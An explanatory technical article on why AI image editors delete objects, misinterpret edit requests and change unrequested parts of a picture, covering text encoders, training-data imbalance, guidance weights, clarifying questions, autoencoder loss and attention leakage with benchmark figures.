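In older editors, a weak text encoder is an obvious possible cause. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the editing models built on it process requests with the text half of CLIP, an OpenAI model from 2021 that learned to match pictures with their captions. A caption's main nouns are often enough to find the right picture, so CLIP could do well in training without learning much grammar.

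*On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) summarizes tests of the resulting weaknesses. In one test, Winoground, models like CLIP must match two pictures to two captions that use the same words in a different order, and they do only slightly better than chance. They also have trouble with spatial relations, negation and counting.

*Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models* (2023) measured how often a caption could be recovered exactly from the text encoder's output alone. A version of CLIP whose text encoder was first trained on ordinary text did 15.7 percentage points better than standard CLIP on captions without negations or multiple objects, and 29 points better on captions with negations. A larger CLIP gained 20.7 points on captions without spatial relations but only 4 on captions with them. So size alone didn't solve the problem, and training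 on ordinary text helped with words like "not".

The tests used captions rather than edit requests and didn't cover comparisons of size such as "smaller", so they don't show that a weak encoder causes clocks to be deleted. Still, an encoder that handles "clock" well and "smaller" badly would plausibly pass on something like "do something to the clock", and removing the clock is one of several edits that would fit.

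Newer editors mostly use a vision-language model instead, which was trained on far more text and takes the source image as input along with the request. This seems to have helped a good deal. As described earlier, models with such encoders were better at finding the right object, and rewording a request affected Qwen-Image much less than it affected the older models. Such an encoder very probably represents "make the clock smaller" correctly, so I expect misreading to explain fewer deletions now than it did in 2023.

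Numbers are still a weak point, however. When the pictures in *LEDGE* contained too few objects, Qwen3-VL generated instructions to add more 33 times and to remove supposed extras 84 times. The detector may have missed some objects, which would make some of the removal instructions reasonable. But a system that makes this mistake will delete objects when the user wanted more of them, even if its generator follows instructions exactly.

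### What the training examples teach

An editing model learns from triplets of a source image, an instruction and the edited image. Collections of millions of before-and-after pictures with notes on what changed are rare, so developers create the triplets themselves.

Brooks, Holynski and Efros (2022), in *InstructPix2Pix*, developed an early way to do this on a large scale. For each of 700 picture captions, they wrote an edit instruction and a new caption describing the edited picture. The instruction for "Girl with horse at sunset", for example, was "change the background to a city". They trained the language model GPT-3 on these examples and used it to generate more than 450,000 others. They then used Stable Diffusion to make a picture for each caption in a pair.

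Two similar captions can produce quite different pictures, so Brooks and colleagues used Prompt-to-Prompt, which makes the second picture reuse part of the first one's internal layout. They generated 100 pairs of pictures for every pair of captions, varying how much the second picture reused, and used CLIP to keep the pairs in which the pictures had changed in the same way as the captions. The model trained on these pairs inherited the limits of these tools. They reported that it struggled with counting and with requests such as "move it to the left of the image".

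Examples of removal are much easier to make. *VibeEdit* (2026) describes a typical process. A program picks an object with clean edges and no prominent shadow or reflection. An inpainting model, which fills in missing parts of pictures, then paints background over it. The original followed by the filled picture is an example of removal. The same pictures in the opposite order are an example of addition, and nobody has to draw the object because the "after" picture is the untouched original.

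Replacement takes more work because the new object has to be drawn, but it only has to look plausible. For a resized clock, the "after" picture has to show the same clock at a different size, with the gap around it filled in. That picture usually comes from an existing editing model, which may fail at this same task.

A filter then discards the failures. Qian, Bocek-Rivele and colleagues (2025), in *Pico-Banana-400K*, had Google's original Nano Banana model carry out 35 types of edit on real photographs, with Gemini-2.5-Pro as the judge. They dropped a request if three attempts failed. The results for edits to whole objects show what this does:

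| Type of edit | Success rate | Examples kept |
|---|---|---|
| Replace an object | 83% | 14,549 |
| Remove an object | 83% | 15,111 |
| Change size, shape or orientation | 66% | 10,787 |
| Move an object | 59% | 6,612 |

If those rates apply to the same requests, Qian and colleagues started with roughly 18,000 removals, 16,000 changes of size, shape or orientation, and 11,000 moves. Filtering would then explain much of the shortage of resizing examples, while moves would already have been scarcer before filtering.

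Other data sets contain a higher proportion of removals. Kuprashevich, Alekseenko and colleagues (2025), in *NoHumansRequired*, released 720,000 triplets, of which about 227,000 are removals and 225,000 are additions. Another 27 operations, including reshaping and recolouring, share about 103,000, and the rest combine several edits. Kuprashevich and colleagues deliberately concentrated on removal because reversing a removal gives a good example of an addition, and they made most of the additions this way. They acknowledge that their method can't produce triplets for edits that the editing model can't perform. This perpetuates the weakness, since a model that is bad at resizing produces few resizing examples for training the next one.

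Reversing and combining edits produces more examples, but they are all built from the edits already there. *VIBE* (2026) reversed each edit and also linked the different edits of one picture to each other, so four edits of a kitchen would yield sixteen further examples, four from reversing and twelve from linking. If none of the four edits is a resizing, none of the sixteen will be a simple resizing either.

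Some collections leave out changes to size or number. *Scalable Minimal-Change Learning for Controllable Image Editing* (2026) limits its instructions to adding, removing, moving, replacing, changing an object's appearance and changing an action, and "appearance" covers only colour, texture or material. *ScaleEdit-12M* (2026), however, has a separate category for changes in number, with its own scoring rules.

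Published datasets often contain fewer examples of resizing, moving and counting than of removal. This imbalance may cause deletions, but that is a conjecture. To test it, someone would have to train the same model on two datasets that differ only in their share of resizing examples, then count how often objects disappear. Kuprashevich and colleagues compared Bagel with and without their data, but that comparison can't isolate the effect of removal examples. Companies such as OpenAI and Google don't publish the mix of edits in their training data.

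A good argument against the idea is that examples of removal nearly always say "remove", "delete" or "erase", and a model should have little trouble telling those words from "make smaller". The apple case fits the data explanation better, because the system had reworded a request about the number of apples as a command beginning with "Remove". In most training examples that begin this way, the named object disappears completely.

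Instructions in these collections may also be too simple to teach careful reading. *Uni-Edit* (2026) describes training Bagel on several open editing data sets while tracking how well it understood pictures, and concludes that the instructions were too coarse to improve that understanding.

### Erasing without redrawing

Even a model that interprets "smaller" correctly has to replace part of the old clock with wall and draw a smaller clock. If the old clock covered about ten by ten positions in the latent and the new one should be half as wide, the new one needs about five by five. Three quarters of the old clock's area therefore has to become wall, so most of the edit is removal, and the smaller clock is difficult to draw. If the model paints the wall but fails to draw the clock, the user gets a bare wall.

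*GenScale* (2026) shows how much information is needed to resize an object. Its correction system specifies the object, its current outline box, the new box, the scaling factor and a point that must stay fixed, such as the base of a vase on a table. Of these details, removal requires only those that locate the object. "Make the clock smaller" gives the object and the direction of change, and the model has to work out the rest.

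An example in *ReasonEdit* fits this explanation. The system had to put a durian on a table and drew two. In its reflection, the system called for removing the left one "so only one remains", but the next picture had no durian. A later attempt got it right. *LEDGE* also includes cases where the editor failed to draw a new object, and an editor can fail in the same way when it has to draw a smaller version of an existing one. Among the Stable Diffusion 1.5 pictures that stayed wrong despite correct instructions, 56 percent still lacked an object that the editor should have added. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 the figure was 29 percent, partly because fewer of its pictures had missing objects to begin with.

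But nobody in these studies watched a resize go wrong step by step, so the explanation remains a conjecture. The errors that Qian and colleagues describe when Nano Banana moved or resized objects were mostly distorted perspective and broken shapes. They don't mention disappearances, so deletion may not be the most common way for a resize to fail.

### Weighing the text against the source image

A model's settings can also push an edit too far. Guidance, as explained earlier, strengthens the influence of the text by comparing an estimate made with the instruction to one made without it. An editing model has a source image too, and Brooks and colleagues gave each its own weight:

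$$\tilde{e} = e(z_t,\varnothing,\varnothing) + s_I\,[e(z_t,c_I,\varnothing) - e(z_t,\varnothing,\varnothing)] + s_T\,[e(z_t,c_I,c_T) - e(z_t,c_I,\varnothing)]$$

Here $z_t$ is the noisy latent at the current step, $c_I$ is the source image, $c_T$ is the instruction, and $\varnothing$ is a blank in place of either. Each $e$ is the network's estimate of the noise, and $\tilde{e}$ is the combined estimate that the sampler uses. The first bracket is the difference the source image makes, scaled by the image weight $s_I$. The second bracket is the further difference the instruction makes, scaled by the text weight $s_T$. During training, the network sometimes received a blank for one or both inputs, so it learned to make all three estimates.

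A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the weights affect two spots on the old clock. The spot near the rim should become wall, and the one at the centre should stay clock. A positive combined estimate pushes a spot towards wall, and a negative one pushes it towards clock. With both inputs blank, the estimate is 0. With only the source image, it is −1 at both spots, because the source shows a clock there. Adding the instruction raises it by 0.20 at the rim and by 0.14 at the centre, where the model is a little unsure. The combined estimate is then $-s_I + 0.20\,s_T$ at the rim and $-s_I + 0.14\,s_T$ at the centre.

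| Image weight | Text weight | Rim | Centre | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 7.5 | +0.30 | −0.15 | The clock shrinks |
| 1.2 | 10 | +0.80 | +0.20 | The clock disappears |
| 1.6 | 7.5 | −0.10 | −0.55 | The clock stays as it was |

A higher text weight enlarges every difference the instruction makes, including slight ones in places that should have stayed the same. This causes over-editing, which in this example is a deletion. A higher image weight overwhelms the instruction and causes under-editing. A real model repeats this over many steps, with thousands of numbers that affect one another, so the switch wouldn't be this clean.

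Brooks and colleagues tested the general trade-off. Raising the text weight gave stronger edits, and raising the image weight kept more of the source image's structure. Text weights from 5 to 10 and image weights from 1 to 1.5 usually worked best, though adjusting both for each picture still helped. *SynCDR* (2024) reports that some edits changed too much when InstructPix2Pix turned photographs of birds into paintings. With the image weight at its minimum of 1, the result was occasionally no longer the same kind of bird. These experiments don't show how often high text weights delete an object, so that part of the clock example is a conjecture.

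The full formula is slow because it runs the network three times at every step. Some later systems kept it anyway, and *AnyEdit* (2024) added a third weight for an extra visual input. *Pinterest Canvas* (2026), which covers Pinterest's image system, describes two shortcuts that need only two runs. One follows the prompt more closely, and the developers preferred it for general editing. The other preserves the source image better but can oversaturate the colours.

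Distillation trains a model to reproduce the guided result in a single run. *MoViE* (2024) did this for a video editor based on InstructPix2Pix and built both weights into the distilled model. Many current editors let users set only one guidance value. Agarwal and colleagues ran FLUX.1 Kontext, whose open version is distilled, with a single value of 2.5. Qwen-Image-Edit isn't distilled in this way, but its example code also sets only the text weight.

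Qwen's single weight is a special case of the older formula. If the image weight is 1, the estimate with both inputs blank cancels out, which leaves

$$\tilde{e} = e(z_t,c_I,\varnothing) + s_T\,[e(z_t,c_I,c_T) - e(z_t,c_I,\varnothing)]$$

The source image still enters both estimates, but there is no longer a separate setting to increase its influence without weakening the instruction's. If a clock keeps vanishing, the user can lower the text weight, but then the clock may not change at all.

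## What do instructions leave unsaid, and does the system ask?

Even if the model interprets "smaller" correctly and can draw a smaller clock, the request leaves several things open. The clock could shrink by a tenth or by half. If it casts a shadow on the wall, the shadow should shrink too, and the model has to fill in the ring of wall that the old clock covered. The user didn't mention the kettle or the tiles, but expects them to stay the same.

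*Editor's Choice* (2026) uses the term "editing degrees of freedom" for the range of valid readings an instruction allows. "Paint the clock red" allows few readings, "make the clock smaller" allows more, and "make the kitchen cosier" allows a great many.

In *Visual Autoregressive Modeling for Instruction-Guided Image Editing* (2025), the very vague requests "look better" and "add some style" did not change the picture, while "make the sky louder" removed a cloud. These are only a handful of samples from one model. *Follow-Your-Shape* (2025) reports something similar for a different kind of editor, where vague prompts often led to weak, diffuse or inconsistent edits.

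### What to keep, what must follow and what still holds

Most of what a user leaves unsaid is about what to preserve. *IMAGAgent* (2026), a system that plans and checks edits, gives its checking model an explicit rule that "only the areas mentioned in the directive can be modified". Real users are probably stricter about preserving people than surroundings. In *I'm happy even though it's not real*, Wu, van den Hoven and colleagues (2026) watched 12 people edit their own photographs with FLUX.1 Kontext. The participants changed surroundings freely but wouldn't accept an edit that affected a person's identity, and faces mattered most.

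Instructions also leave out changes that must follow from the requested one. If the clock shrinks, for example, its shadow and any reflection in a window must shrink too. The edit described earlier that removed a cigarette but left the smoking pose failed to make such a change. A checker that applied *IMAGAgent*'s preservation rule literally would reject a picture in which the shadow had correctly shrunk, because the instruction didn't mention the shadow. A system has to work out which unmentioned changes the edit requires before it can penalize the rest.

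Earlier requests may also still apply. If the user said three messages ago that everything new in the kitchen should be brass, a lamp added now should be brass too, unless they have since changed their mind. The system can find this in the conversation without asking, but it may not be visible in the current picture or the latest message.

### When another model fills the gaps

When ChatGPT wrote captions for DALL-E 3, the two models had to make up anything the user hadn't mentioned. Current editors also receive the picture, so a rewritten request only has to make the user's words more specific. A small rewording can still specify the wrong edit. If the kitchen request becomes "Replace the clock with a smaller one," it tells the editor to replace the clock instead of altering it, so the editor may invent new numerals.

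For *REALEDIT*, Sushko, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2025) collected photo-editing requests from Reddit and had GPT-4o reduce each one to its key requirements. One person loved a photograph of themselves and their mother at a grandmother's wake, but whoever took it had "put filters all over it", and they wanted it to look more natural. GPT-4o turned this into "Restore image damage and enhance clarity", which leaves out the filters, the most useful clue. The original message mentions no damage, and undoing a filter might well make a photo less crisp. Sushko and colleagues present this as an example of successful clean-up. GPT-4o was preparing a data set rather than serving a user, so the example doesn't show how often chat products make this mistake. But they have to do much the same job when someone sends a rambling message.

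Systems from 2026 often use a much more capable model to plan the image before the generator draws it. *Qwen-Image-Agent* (2026) pairs GPT-5.5 with Qwen-Image-2.0 and searches the web for text and pictures before drawing. The planner then has more knowledge for filling gaps in the request, but also more opportunities to add something the user didn't want.

Some developers try to limit this in the planner's instructions. *EditAgent* (2026) tells its planner to state what changes and what stays, account for the scene's lighting and scale, and carry earlier constraints forward. The planner's output must request exactly the user's edit, with "no added requirement". *APE* (2026) first decides whether to rewrite the request at all. It leaves clear requests alone, such as simple removals and colour changes, because extra detail "could confuse" the editor. These rules are sensible, but a planner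 can break them, as language models do with other instructions.

*EditThinker* (2025) adds detail to the request after an edit fails. A vision-language model checks the result, much as in *ReasonEdit*, and revises the request to address the error. If details were lost, it adds an instruction to preserve them, and if the scale is wrong, it adds a size. For the bare wall, it might write "keep the same clock on the wall, about two thirds as wide". By then the planner can see what went wrong, but the system has to draw the picture again.

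### Keeping track of earlier requests

*Edit-R2* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces MICE-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether models remember what a user has already said. It has 720 sessions of three edits each. In half of them, the user sets a lasting rule, such as requiring everything added or changed to be purple. In the other half, later requests use words like "it" and "there", so a model can follow "change its color" only if it knows what the previous edit was about.

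Three measures score each result:

- Instruction following is 1 if the model carried out the latest request and 0 if it didn't. An object detector checks additions, removals and positions, and a vision-language model checks changes such as colour.
- Content consistency runs from 0 to 1 and compares the background and the unchanged objects with those in the original picture.
- Global awareness is 1 or 0. A model judge goes through the session one edit at a time and checks both the request and any lasting rule. If any edit fails, the score is 0.

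For instruction following and global awareness, Ye and colleagues report the share of previously successful sessions that succeed again at each edit. Multiplying the three rates for global awareness therefore gives a rough estimate of how many sessions stay correct to the end:

| Model | First edit | Second edit | Third edit | All three (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1 | 61% | 60% | 53% | 19% |
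| Edit-R2 | 51% | 58% | 59% | 17% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 60% | 46% | 52% | 15% |
| Bagel | 45% | 40% | 44% | 8% |
| Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 | 53% | 47% | 21% | 5% |

Even the best of these models lost track of something, or failed to draw it, in about four sessions out of five. Qwen-Image-Edit was at a disadvantage because it isn't designed to take a conversation as input, so Ye and colleagues gave it the original picture with all the instructions so far joined together.

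Edit-R2 is their attempt at a remedy, built on Bagel. Bagel receives the whole history of pictures and messages, but its attention to the early messages weakens as the history grows. Edit-R2 therefore restates the request before each edit, replacing words like "it" with the object's name and adding any rule that still applies. For example, "Add a lamp there" might become "add a brass lamp to the left of the stove".

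Reinforcement learning then trains the restating and the drawing together. The model makes six attempts at an edit, each attempt gets the average of the three scores, and training shifts the model towards the better ones. Only the finished picture is scored, so a restatement gets credit only if it leads to a good edit. Early in training, some restatements got the user's request wrong or mentioned things that weren't in the picture. The training procedure stops an attempt once its score falls below 0.5, so that later edits don't build on the mistake.

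On the second edit, adding restatement to Bagel without this training raised global awareness only from 40 to 46 percent. Training the drawing without restatement also gave 46 percent, while the full method gave 58 percent. Content consistency still fell over the three edits, from 89 to 79 for Edit-R2 and from 75 to 61 for GPT-Image-1.

The test suits Edit-R2 rather well, because Edit-R2's training sessions came from the same process as the benchmark and its prompt for restating requests targets the two problems in the test. The judge's ratings for global awareness matched people's on 81.5 percent of 400 edits, so a gap of a few points between models may not mean much.

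Users also change their minds within a single message. Wang, Lin and Zhao (2026), in *What Stays in the Picture?*, generated long requests that add objects to a scene and then revise or cancel some of them, leaving five objects, each with its own attributes and position. Five editors received 200 of these requests directly, and none produced a single fully correct picture. This is a very strict standard, and Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 still got 54 percent of the objects right.

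Different ways of preparing the request helped that editor by different amounts:

| Preparation | Completely correct |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Split into successive edits | 1% |
| Rewritten as one prompt by a general model | 5.5% |
| Rewritten by a model trained for this task | 11% |
| Trained rewriting, with staged drawing, checks and retries | 39.5% |

Splitting the request works poorly, partly because the editor carries out steps that a later clause cancels. With the trained rewriter, 92 percent of the objects were correct but only 11 percent of the pictures were, so much of the remaining difficulty was in getting everything right in the same picture. The rewriter also had an advantage because its 9,000 training examples used the same sentence templates as the test.

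### Systems that ask

A system can't recover the size of the clock from the conversation if the user never gave one. It has to guess or ask.

*Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty* (Hahn, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes prototypes built at Google DeepMind that show users their guesses and ask questions. A language model turns the request into a "belief graph", a chart of what the picture may contain, with a probability for each guess. For a request about a homemade breakfast, it might give a 35 percent chance that there should be a fork. The user can correct the graph directly or answer questions.

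One version picks its next question by multiplying each detail's importance by the entropy of its guesses about that detail, a measure of how uncertain they are. Suppose it gives a 40 percent chance that the clock should be two thirds of its old width, a 40 percent chance that it should be half, and a 20 percent chance that it should be a quarter. The entropy is 1.05. If it gives a 95 percent chance that plain wall should fill the gap, the entropy for that detail is only 0.20. It will ask about the clock's size unless the wall is far more important.

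Hahn and colleagues tested the agents with users simulated by language models, which had a detailed description of a target picture. After 15 questions, the best agent's pictures were closer to the target than pictures drawn without asking, with a similarity of 0.69 against 0.54 on one test set. Human raters compared four pictures for each request, three of them from asking agents. They chose one of those three as closest in content about 80 percent of the time, only slightly more than the 75 percent expected from random choices. The preference was stronger for style.

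Asking also helped in studies with real users. In *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation*, Wen, Hegemann and colleagues (2026) had 128 people choose a design task within a set theme, such as a logo or a bedroom. Half wrote and revised prompts themselves. The other half answered questions by choosing between sample pictures, and a language model wrote the prompt. People who answered questions rated the match between the result and their intention 19.8 percent higher. In a separate test with simulated users, having a language model improve the prompt without asking questions helped much less. On professional design tasks, similarity to the target rose from 0.47 to 0.51 with automatic rewriting and to 0.61 with questions.

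The quality of the questions matters a good deal. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, removed details from full picture descriptions and trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to recover them by questioning a simulated user. With one question per missing detail, the trained model recovered 78 percent of the details and the untrained model 28 percent. Both recovered about 14 percent without questions, so the training had improved the model's questions rather than its guesses.

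They then had 76 people describe a target picture and answer questions for as long as they liked, over 456 rounds in total. The final picture's similarity to the target rose by 0.016 with the trained model and 0.009 with the untrained one, on a scale with a maximum of 1. The trained model's gain was about twice as large, but both gains were small.

All three studies are about making new pictures. An edit starts from an image that already settles most of the details, so there is less to ask about and probably less to gain from asking. There is little evidence on whether current assistants ask when they should. *DeskCraft* (2026), a test for agents that operate desktop software, includes a case in which the user opens a product photo and says only "make an annotated camera explainer". The agent is supposed to ask what to label before it starts editing.

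### What asking costs, and when to act first

In the study by Pranav and colleagues, people answered an average of 2.8 questions per round from the trained model and 4.9 from the untrained one. The trained model's questions were longer, and so were the answers, but its rounds took 440 seconds compared with 534 for the untrained model, including the time spent writing the first prompt. Rounds with better questions were therefore faster than rounds with worse ones. The study doesn't show whether asking is faster than drawing immediately and correcting the result, because every participant was offered questions.

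Wen and colleagues gave both of their groups up to 15 minutes and found no significant difference in reported workload. Some participants found the questions too long or wanted to skip one. In the logs, people who were asked questions answered about 11 on average and still requested about 6 pictures each, so the questions didn't replace trial and error.

Pranav and colleagues define the value of a question $a$, given the conversation so far $h$, as

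$$V(a \mid h) = \mathbb{E}_{o \mid h,a}\left[\max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y) \mid h,a,o]\right] - \max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y) \mid h]$$

Here $o$ is the user's answer, $y$ is the system's output, and $U$ is how much the user values that output. The first term is the system's best expected result once it has the answer, and the second is its best expected result without it. If every likely answer would lead to the same picture, the question has no value.

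A question also takes time, and so does a wrong guess. Suppose the first guess is right with probability $p$, a wrong one costs $r$ seconds to notice, correct and redraw, and a question takes $q$ seconds. If one answer or one correction settles the matter, asking saves time when

$$q < (1-p)\,r$$

If a correction takes 45 seconds and the system guesses right 60 percent of the time (both figures are invented), asking saves time on average if it takes less than 18 seconds. If the system guesses right 90 percent of the time, the limit falls to 4.5 seconds, which is barely enough to read a question.

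This is the main argument for acting first on small, clear requests. A picture also gives the user something to react to, and many people can tell that a clock is too small more easily than they can say how wide it should be. The system can state its assumption along with the result, for example that it made the clock two thirds as wide, so the user knows what to correct. Users can also make corrections with sketches and comments on the picture.

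Asking makes more sense when the likely readings of a request lead to very different pictures, when generating an image is slow, or when a mistake would carry over into later edits. Hahn and colleagues surveyed 143 regular users of image generators, and 55 percent said they were often or very often frustrated by how many times they had to revise a prompt. About 91 percent thought clarifying questions could help, although they were judging a proposed feature they had not used.

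Letting the model decide when to stop asking questions doesn't fully solve the problem. When Pranav and colleagues tried this with their trained models, the models usually stopped too soon and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points fewer of the hidden details. Stopping early would do little harm for "make the clock smaller", since there is only one thing worth asking. It would matter much more for the camera explainer, where the user has yet to say which parts need labels.

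## Why does an edit to one part alter the rest of the picture?

Even an unambiguous request can change parts of the picture that the user never mentioned. In *Visual Generation in the New Era*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had Google's Nano Banana fill in a blank four-panel manga page, one panel per request. The top-left panel showed a girl standing outside an antique shop, and the top-right panel showed her pushing the door open. The third request was only for a close-up of her surprised face in the empty bottom-left panel. Nano Banana drew the close-up, but it also changed the girl's expression in the top-left panel.

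Over the four requests, the finished panels also picked up speckles like those in a heavily compressed JPEG. Small lettering blurred, and line weights and shading shifted. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the way the system compresses and redraws the whole page every time. That is a natural explanation for the speckles and blurred letters, but a less convincing one for a changed expression. It is also an inference from the pictures, because Google doesn't publish how Nano Banana works. The request for a surprised face may have affected both faces, or the model may have redrawn the first one the way it usually draws such a face.

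### What the autoencoder loses

Because the autoencoder loses some detail, the user would get back a slightly different picture even if the generator copied the source image's latent perfectly. Researchers often measure this difference with the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, in decibels. For colour values from 0 to 255,

$$\text{PSNR} = 20\log_{10}\frac{255}{e}$$

where $e$ is the root-mean-square error, a kind of average error per colour value. A higher PSNR is better, and a gain of 6 decibels halves the error.

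Kirillov, Parkhomenko and colleagues (2026), in *KVAE-3.0*, ran 5,000 everyday photographs through the autoencoders of FLUX.1 and FLUX.2. The figures for Qwen's autoencoders come from the *Qwen-Image-VAE-2.0 Technical Report* (2026). The last column follows from the formula:

| Autoencoder | Test pictures | PSNR | Typical error (of 255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 | Everyday photographs | 29.9 | 8.2 |
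| FLUX.2 | Everyday photographs | 31.4 | 6.9 |
| Qwen-Image | Small pictures, 256 pixels a side | 33.4 | 5.4 |
| Qwen-Image | Faces, about 1,000 pixels a side | 38.8 | 2.9 |
| Qwen-Image-VAE-2.0 | Faces, about 1,000 pixels a side | 39.1 | 2.8 |

The last row is for the version with the same compression as the autoencoder in Qwen-Image-2.0. The FLUX and Qwen rows use different pictures, so comparing them doesn't show which is better. *i1* (2026) lists 31.5 for FLUX.2 and 33.4 for Qwen-Image on the same small pictures.

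An error of 8 is about 3 percent of the range, which is hard to see on a plain wall. Fine detail degrades more. In Qwen-Image's first autoencoder, each position in the latent represents a patch of 8 by 8 pixels, or 192 colour values, with 16 numbers. A numeral on the kitchen clock might be about 8 pixels tall, so nearly all of it could fall within a single patch.

*RoAR-VAE* (Yue, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested how well autoencoders preserve small text and small faces in pictures 256 pixels a side. FLUX.1's autoencoder reproduced 52 percent of the small text correctly, and FLUX.2's reproduced 67 percent. The similarity of small faces to the originals, on a scale where 1 means the same face, was 0.53 for FLUX.1 and 0.63 for FLUX.2. The test is hard because the text covers so few pixels; in a picture 1,024 pixels a side, the same text would cover sixteen times as many. In the text-heavy examples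 shown in *i1*, the autoencoders of FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image reproduced the characters faithfully.

In a single edit, the autoencoder mostly alters details a few pixels wide. It could slightly change a tiny face on a manga page or turn a clock's numerals into dots, but it wouldn't move a kettle or give the tiles a new pattern.

### How a word reaches the wrong object

Larger changes come from the generator. Attention is the calculation that lets each position in the new picture draw on the other positions, the source image and the request. For position $i$, the network computes a score $s_{ij}$ for each item $j$ it could draw on, then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

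$$w_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}$$

Suppose a patch of the kettle has a score of 3 for the same patch in the source image, 1 for the word "smaller" and 0 for a patch of the clock. These scores give weights of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The kettle patch depends mostly on the source image, but "smaller" still has some influence on it, because no finite score gives a weight of exactly zero. The network repeats this calculation in every layer and at every step. Training weakens irrelevant influences, but not always enough to keep them from affecting the picture.

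*BindEdit* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calls the failures attention leakage and describes two forms. In one example, the editor was supposed to turn two birds into a teddy bear and a cat. The words for both new objects affected both birds, and the editor produced a single blend of bear and cat. In the other, a picture showed four paintings of dogs, and three were supposed to become two birds and a rabbit. The new animals kept doglike features because the words "a dog", meant for the painting that should stay, still strongly influenced the other three.

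To test whether attention was responsible, Park and colleagues measured how much of a word's influence falls in the right place:

$$S = \frac{W_{\text{in}}}{W_{\text{in}} + W_{\text{out}}}$$

Here $W_{\text{in}}$ is the word's total attention weight inside its own region, and $W_{\text{out}}$ is the total outside. If "cat" has a total of 60 inside and 20 outside, the ratio is 60/(60 + 20) = 0.75. The method adjusts the latent during drawing to raise this ratio, and does the same for attention between parts of the picture. In the paper's examples, animals that had blended together then came out separate, which is good evidence that leakage causes at least some of the blending. But the editor used in those examples takes an older approach, turning the source image back into noise and redrawing it from a new description. Current instruction-based editors may leak less, or differently.

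The manga page seems a likely place for leakage, since two of its panels show the same girl and the request concerned only one of them. Pictures with several pieces of text have a similar problem. *Edit Fidelity Field* (2026) tested a standard editor on 50 pictures, including receipts and app screenshots, by asking it to change one piece of text in each. The editor got the requested text right 84 percent of the time, but it altered 94 percent of the other text areas. Their average PSNR was 22.4, which corresponds to an error of about 19 out of 255, more than twice the typical error of the FLUX autoencoders on photographs. The comparison is rough because text is harder for an autoencoder to reproduce than most of a photograph, but the generator probably caused much of the error.

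Cutting the connections to the rest of the picture would stop the leakage but make the edit worse. A smaller clock has to match the room's light, and the wall filled in around it has to match the existing wall. *SpotEdit* (2025) reports that simply leaving the unedited areas out of the calculation can noticeably reduce the quality of the edit, because the redrawn area loses its context.

### Redrawing what the model expects

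A generator has learned what pictures usually look like, and it fills in details from that knowledge wherever the source image doesn't determine them firmly enough. Wu and colleagues gave Nano Banana a picture of scattered jigsaw pieces showing hot air balloons and told it to reassemble them without inventing anything. The result had the right subject, colourful balloons against a blue sky. But the model had drawn new balloon-like textures, fused some pieces together and dissolved the tabs that should have interlocked, instead of moving the pieces into place.

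In another of their tests, Nano Banana made a cat twice as large, as requested. When it was then asked to add a mouse beside the cat, it did, but the cat shrank back to roughly its original size and its expression changed. The cat may have shrunk because cats of ordinary size are more typical of the pictures the model learned from, though a single example can't rule out chance.

Chow, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *EditMGT* that diffusion models are especially prone to unrequested changes because they refine the whole picture at every step. Their editor represents the picture as a grid of tokens, all blank at first, and fills in the ones it is most confident about first. It can restore the source image's tokens wherever attention to the instruction is weak. If the threshold for "weak" is too high, the editor returns the source image unedited.

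This design gives the system a direct way to leave an area alone, but it didn't produce the smallest changes overall. On one standard test set, EditMGT's average pixel difference was 0.093, compared with 0.070 for the diffusion editor AnyEdit. This suggests that a diffusion model can stay close to the source image when its training is good enough. It doesn't show that AnyEdit is better, because a low difference can also mean that an editor changed too little.

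### Changes that belong elsewhere in the picture

Some changes far from the target are correct, like the clock's shadow shrinking. If someone asks a model to switch off the kitchen lamp, almost every pixel should get darker. *PICABench* (2025) tested most of the leading models of the time on physical effects like these and found that they still had a lot of trouble.

*EffectLearner* (2026), which removes objects from video, lists in detail the effects an object can have on the rest of a scene: shadows, reflections, light that it gives off or blocks, distortion through glass, a second copy in a mirror, and traces such as ripples, smoke or dust. It also warns against confusing the target's shadow with an unrelated one nearby. Removing the wrong shadow would be an unrequested change.

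An editor therefore can't ignore everything beyond a certain distance from the clock. *Geometric Image Editing via Effects-Sensitive In-Context Inpainting with Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes the ideal attention for moving or resizing an object as strong on the object and its shadow or reflection, wherever they fall, and very weak everywhere else.

This makes unrequested changes hard to measure. *Edit Spillover as a Probe* (2026) draws a box around the edit and counts the pixels outside it that change by more than 15 out of 255. If the clock's shadow extends beyond the box and correctly shrinks, the pixels that change there count too. So do some of the autoencoder's errors, since a typical error of 8 means some pixels are off by more than 15. Someone still has to work out which of the counted changes were wrong.

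### Asking for no change at all

A no-op instruction, which asks the editor to leave the picture unchanged, avoids this difficulty because every difference between the source image and the result is an error. *On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multi-Turn Image Editing* (Zhao, Zhuo and Elhoseiny, 2026) tested editors with the request "Make everything unchanged", and the editors altered the picture anyway. The errors from a single request may be too small to see, but they added up until they were obvious when the researchers fed each result back in with the same request.

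Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do DiT Editors Drift?*, ran this test for ten rounds on four editors, using 120 photographs and illustrations. These are the results for photographs of creatures:

| Editor | Pixel difference | LPIPS | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 Klein 9B | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| Seedream 4.0 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Qwen-Image-2.0 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| SD3-UE | 0.42 | 0.87 | 0.03 |

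For an unchanged picture, the first two measures are 0 and SSIM, which compares local structure, is 1. By the tenth round, SD3-UE, an editor based on Stable Diffusion 3, had preserved almost none of the original structure. Even FLUX.2, the most stable of the four, had clearly changed the picture.

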